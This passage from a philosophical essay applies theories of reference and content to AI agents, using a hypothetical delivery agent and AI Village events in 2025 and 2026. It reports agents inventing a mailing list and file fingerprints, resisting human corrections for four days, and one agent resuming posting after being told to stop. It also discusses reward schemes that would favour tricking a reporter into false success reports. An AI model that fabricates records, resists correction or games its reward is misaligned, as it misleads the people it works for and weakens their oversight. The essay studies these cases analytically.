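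More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that predicting text can sometimes be enough. Researchers trained a model only on transcripts of Othello games and found internal states that tracked which player held each square. When they changed the state for one square, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. But a shop's deliveries are much less orderly than a board game, which has strict rules and few pieces.

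By this account, Dana's "done" does much less than a training signal. It enters the text that the model is working from and may change what the agent does next, but it does not change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss a similar arrangement in SayCan, a system in which a language model breaks a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot, which, unlike Dana, cannot write back. The robot moves through a real kitchen, but its successes and failures never alter the model. Adding the robot therefore gives the model's states no connection to apples that they didn't already have.

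A model can still learn something temporarily from messages. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that a model can learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, such as colour words paired with numerical colour codes, and then get the code for a new colour right or wrong. Several messages from Dana about which deliveries had worked might likewise set a standard for the next delivery. What the model learned would be lost when the conversation ended unless the agent wrote it down.

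Agents do write things down, which makes it unclear where to look for content. In a 2026 post on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether content belongs to the underlying model, to the whole system of memory and tools, or to a loop of actions over time. Suppose the shop's agent keeps addresses that led to deliveries and deletes those that led to complaints. The entries in its customer file then have a history of selection, but the model's weights have no such history involving Mill Lane.

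The company could also train the model on its shop's results. Suppose Dana has the same delivery rates as the literal courier, and the company rewards the model each time Dana writes "done".

| When Dana writes "done" | Reward if the address is right | Reward if it is wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only after a delivery | 95% | 2% | 93 points |
| After every delivery and half the failures | 97.5% | 51% | 46.5 points |
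| Every time | 100% | 100% | 0 |

If Dana is honest, training strongly favours internal states that track where customers live. The reward depends on Dana's message, but correct addresses increase it only because they get kettles delivered. If Dana always writes "done", correct addresses don't increase the reward. Even with an honest Dana, the company would also reward any trick that got Dana to write "done" early. Training on reports therefore gives a model functions directed at deliveries only to the extent that the reports are hard to get without deliveries.

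The same weakness affects the argument about truthfulness, because the people who rank a model's answers can be wrong. If they reliably prefer a confident falsehood, training selects for what pleases them. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2026) objects more generally that a model's history of selection "borrows its world-connection from human raters". Theories that rely on such a history became credible through their application to animals, whose internal states helped them feed or flee. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, similarly argue that models avoid the problem of connecting symbols to the world by exploiting content that people have already connected to it.

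Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that models depend on people for their connection with the world, but they point out that most humans also depend on others for their connection with enriched uranium and can still talk about it. This is a good answer to the objection that a model's connection is borrowed. It doesn't settle whether the model is connected to the truth through people or directly to the raters' opinions, since both would usually produce the same scores.

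### The event in Dolores Park

In June 2025, people sent reports and corrections to a group of AI agents organising an event. The agents were part of the AI Village, a project run by AI Digest. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, four agents worked for two hours a day, each with its own computer and internet access, and shared a chat that visitors could join. They chose their own goal, "Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person."

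OpenAI's o3 took charge of finding a venue and invented a budget for it. Claude Sonnet 3.7 negotiated with one venue by email before learning that it cost $7,500. The agents then tried free venues, including a library in Oakland, until the organisers told them to give up and pick a park. The agent o3 chose Dolores Park in San Francisco, and Sonnet made a sign-up form and advertised on Twitter.

On 17 June, the day before the event, Larissa Schiavo answered a tweet asking for someone to run it on site. In *Primary Hope*, Schiavo recalls that Sonnet replied within 15 minutes with the time, the spot in the park and an expected attendance of 20 to 25. AI Digest counted 23 people. Schiavo read the agents' science fiction story aloud, and the audience voted on what should happen next. At the first vote, Schiavo stated the numbers clearly so that the agents could pick them up from the livestream.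 When the winning choice led to a slide that made no sense, Schiavo told the agents in the chat, and they edited the slides.

The agents then decided to reward Schiavo with food and, without a credit card, tried one delivery website after another to order a cheese pizza. While they were trying, a man from a running group picnicking nearby offered the audience some spare cheese pizzas. The pizza arrived and people said so, which would put this case in the first row of the table, but the agents' orders had nothing to do with it. A bare report that the pizza was there could easily have misled the agents. AI Digest's day-by-day account, *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, quotes a message from somebody in the park telling Claude Opus 4, "You didn't order anything."

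### The list that never existed

While the agents were promoting the event, o3 mentioned a 93-person mailing list that it had made up. It told Sonnet to look the list up, and Sonnet took this as an instruction to create an empty file called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93", after the title of the story. All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the missing contacts. Several people told them that the file had never existed, but the agents kept searching.

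According to the day-by-day account, a language model's summary that may contain errors, o3 also reported digital fingerprints for files that weren't there. In the same account, Adam, one of the organisers, told the agents "categorically" that they had not lost any sign-ups. He said one of them had hallucinated the information "and then you all recorded it to your memory".

Claude Opus 4 eventually tried to rebuild the list of 93 people from its mailbox, and produced one containing the agents and the project's helpdesk. Sonnet made a similar list and added three venues. After the four days, the agents gave up and recognised that the original list had never existed.

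### What "the list" and "the event" referred to

The chain of uses goes back from Opus or Sonnet to o3's message and stops there. On Kripke's picture, the other agents could borrow the phrase from o3 as people borrow a name, but there was no list at the start of the chain, so "the list" referred to nothing. The phrase still had a meaning, because "mailing list", "people" and "93" are ordinary English, and together they describe what would have counted as the list.

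Success semantics gives a similar result. The agents' searches would have succeeded only if a file with those contacts had existed, so they falsely believed that such a file existed. Neither theory requires a real list to explain what the agents were looking for. A theory that required every thought to be causally connected to its object would have more trouble explaining this, although it could apply to the words separately.

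Once Sonnet's empty file existed, "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93" was the name of a real file, and an agent could use the name to refer to it. But finding that file didn't end the search, because the agents wanted the 93 contacts. The lists that Opus and Sonnet put together weren't what "the list" had referred to all along either. If "the list" had meant whatever the agents ended up with, a list made up mostly of the agents themselves would have counted as the one they were looking for.

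Like "the parcel for order 4417" before Dana reached for the shelf, "the event" had no referent when the agents began to use it, but people later supplied one. The agents' plans changed from a hired venue to a library and then to a park, but each plan developed from the one before, and Sonnet's messages told people where to go under the final plan. People came to Dolores Park on 18 June because of those messages, and by coming they made that particular gathering the event the agents had been organising.

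The agents had set out to celebrate with 100 people, but "the event" referred to a gathering that 23 people attended. If the phrase had meant "the celebration with 100 people", there would have been no event, and Sonnet could not have told Schiavo to expect 20 to 25 people at it. An agent can refer to a gathering that falls short of the agent's goal, just as a customer can complain about a parcel that arrived without the kettle they ordered.

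The people who came made it true that there was an event. They did not decide what "the event" meant, and they could not have made the phrase refer to a different picnic by going to that one instead. Their role was closer to Dana's choice of one kettle from six than to a doctor's authority over what "arthritis" means.

### Does deference require accepting correction?

Burge's patient accepts his doctor's correction about arthritis, whereas the agents in the Village resisted correction for four days. The two corrections were of different kinds, so the agents' resistance does not show that they failed to defer to people about what their words meant.

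The doctor's correction was about what "arthritis" applies to. People in the Village told the agents that a particular mailing list did not exist, not that they had misunderstood the term "mailing list". This contradicts the agents' claim that "the list is in our files" only if both sides mean the same thing by "list". The agents refused to accept what they were told, but they could still have been deferring completely to people about what words mean. Similarly, a patient who insists that his X-ray must be in the hospital's files, when the hospital never took one, still understands the word "X-ray".

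A proper test would involve correcting the agent's use of a word. Suppose the shop agent has told a customer that a tracked parcel is registered, and the clerk explains that "registered" applies only to parcels in the official record. An agent that defers should tell the customer that its earlier message was false and change its other entries for tracked parcels. If it replied that the parcel was registered in its own sense of the word, it would be treating itself as the authority on what the word means. If it corrected only the entry for the parcel the clerk mentioned, it might just be doing as it was told.

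Accepting every correction would not show deference either. According to the day-by-day account, the agents spent hours distracted by visitors who posted material about liberating AI consciousness, so they did not generally resist what people told them. An agent that relies on the post office for the meaning of "registered" should give the clerk's word more weight than a passing stranger's. A test therefore has to vary who makes the correction as well as its content.

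An agent may also fail to change for a simpler reason than refusing to defer. The agents had written the false list into their memories, where they could read it again in a later session. AI Digest remarks that some information entered the group's memory while some "just completely bounce[d] off", and it had not worked out why. The correction may have affected an agent's reply that day and then been lost, while the false entry stayed in memory.

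The same agents accepted some other corrections. When a person pointed out that the sign-up form was broken, Sonnet went to fix it. A broken form is easy to check and gives an agent something to repair. But one failed search doesn't prove that a file is missing, so an agent can always look in another folder.

If an agent understood the clerk, accepted that the clerk was in a position to know, and still insisted that every tracked parcel was registered, it would not be deferring. But its word "registered" could still have the ordinary reference, as Cappelen and Deutsch's example of an anarchist who refuses to follow other people's use of names suggests. So whether an agent accepts correction shows whether it defers, but it shows what the agent's words refer to only if reference depends on deference.

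### Newer agents in 2026

The search for the list shows how a group of agents behaved in mid-2025. By June 2026, when the Village held another event in San Francisco, newer models had replaced them. AI Digest's *Village Echoes* includes a summary of that event, again written by a language model and possibly inaccurate.

The agents had decided not to print QR codes on the event's materials. Schiavo, who was helping again, objected, and they reversed the policy within the hour. On the night of the event, an attendee called Toshi held a coat hanger up to the camera. One agent identified it as a utility knife, another as cloth or a strap, and the third as a blank white rectangle. Soon afterwards, Claude Opus 4.8 told the audience that the agents had made this mistake confidently.

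The coat hanger is a better example of accepting correction than the QR codes, because an agent can follow advice about printing without giving up any belief. But the correction was about an object, not a word. The agent that answered "knife" was wrong because "knife" kept its usual meaning, whatever the agent applied it to.

Another agent, DeepSeek-V3.2, was posting monitoring updates about every two minutes until an automated system told it to stop and do something productive. It paused for eight minutes, then resumed posting. The agent failed to follow the instruction, but because the instruction came from software, this is little evidence of how it defers to people. As in the search for the list, the message briefly changed what the agent did but not what it went back to doing.

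More than 70 people had signed up online, but only 15 came. The agents could barely see the room, so they needed the people in it to tell them what was happening.

These incidents suggest that some 2026 agents can quickly give up a plan or a mistaken identification. They do not show whether the same agents would have abandoned the missing list any sooner, because none of them involved a false entry that several agents had saved and kept rereading. To test this, researchers could plant such an entry, have someone with access to the records correct it, and check what the agents do the next day. In the shop, an agent that thanks Dana but then posts the invoice to 21 Mill Lane has not accepted the correction, which should change the address on the invoice and the delivery charge as well as the next message.
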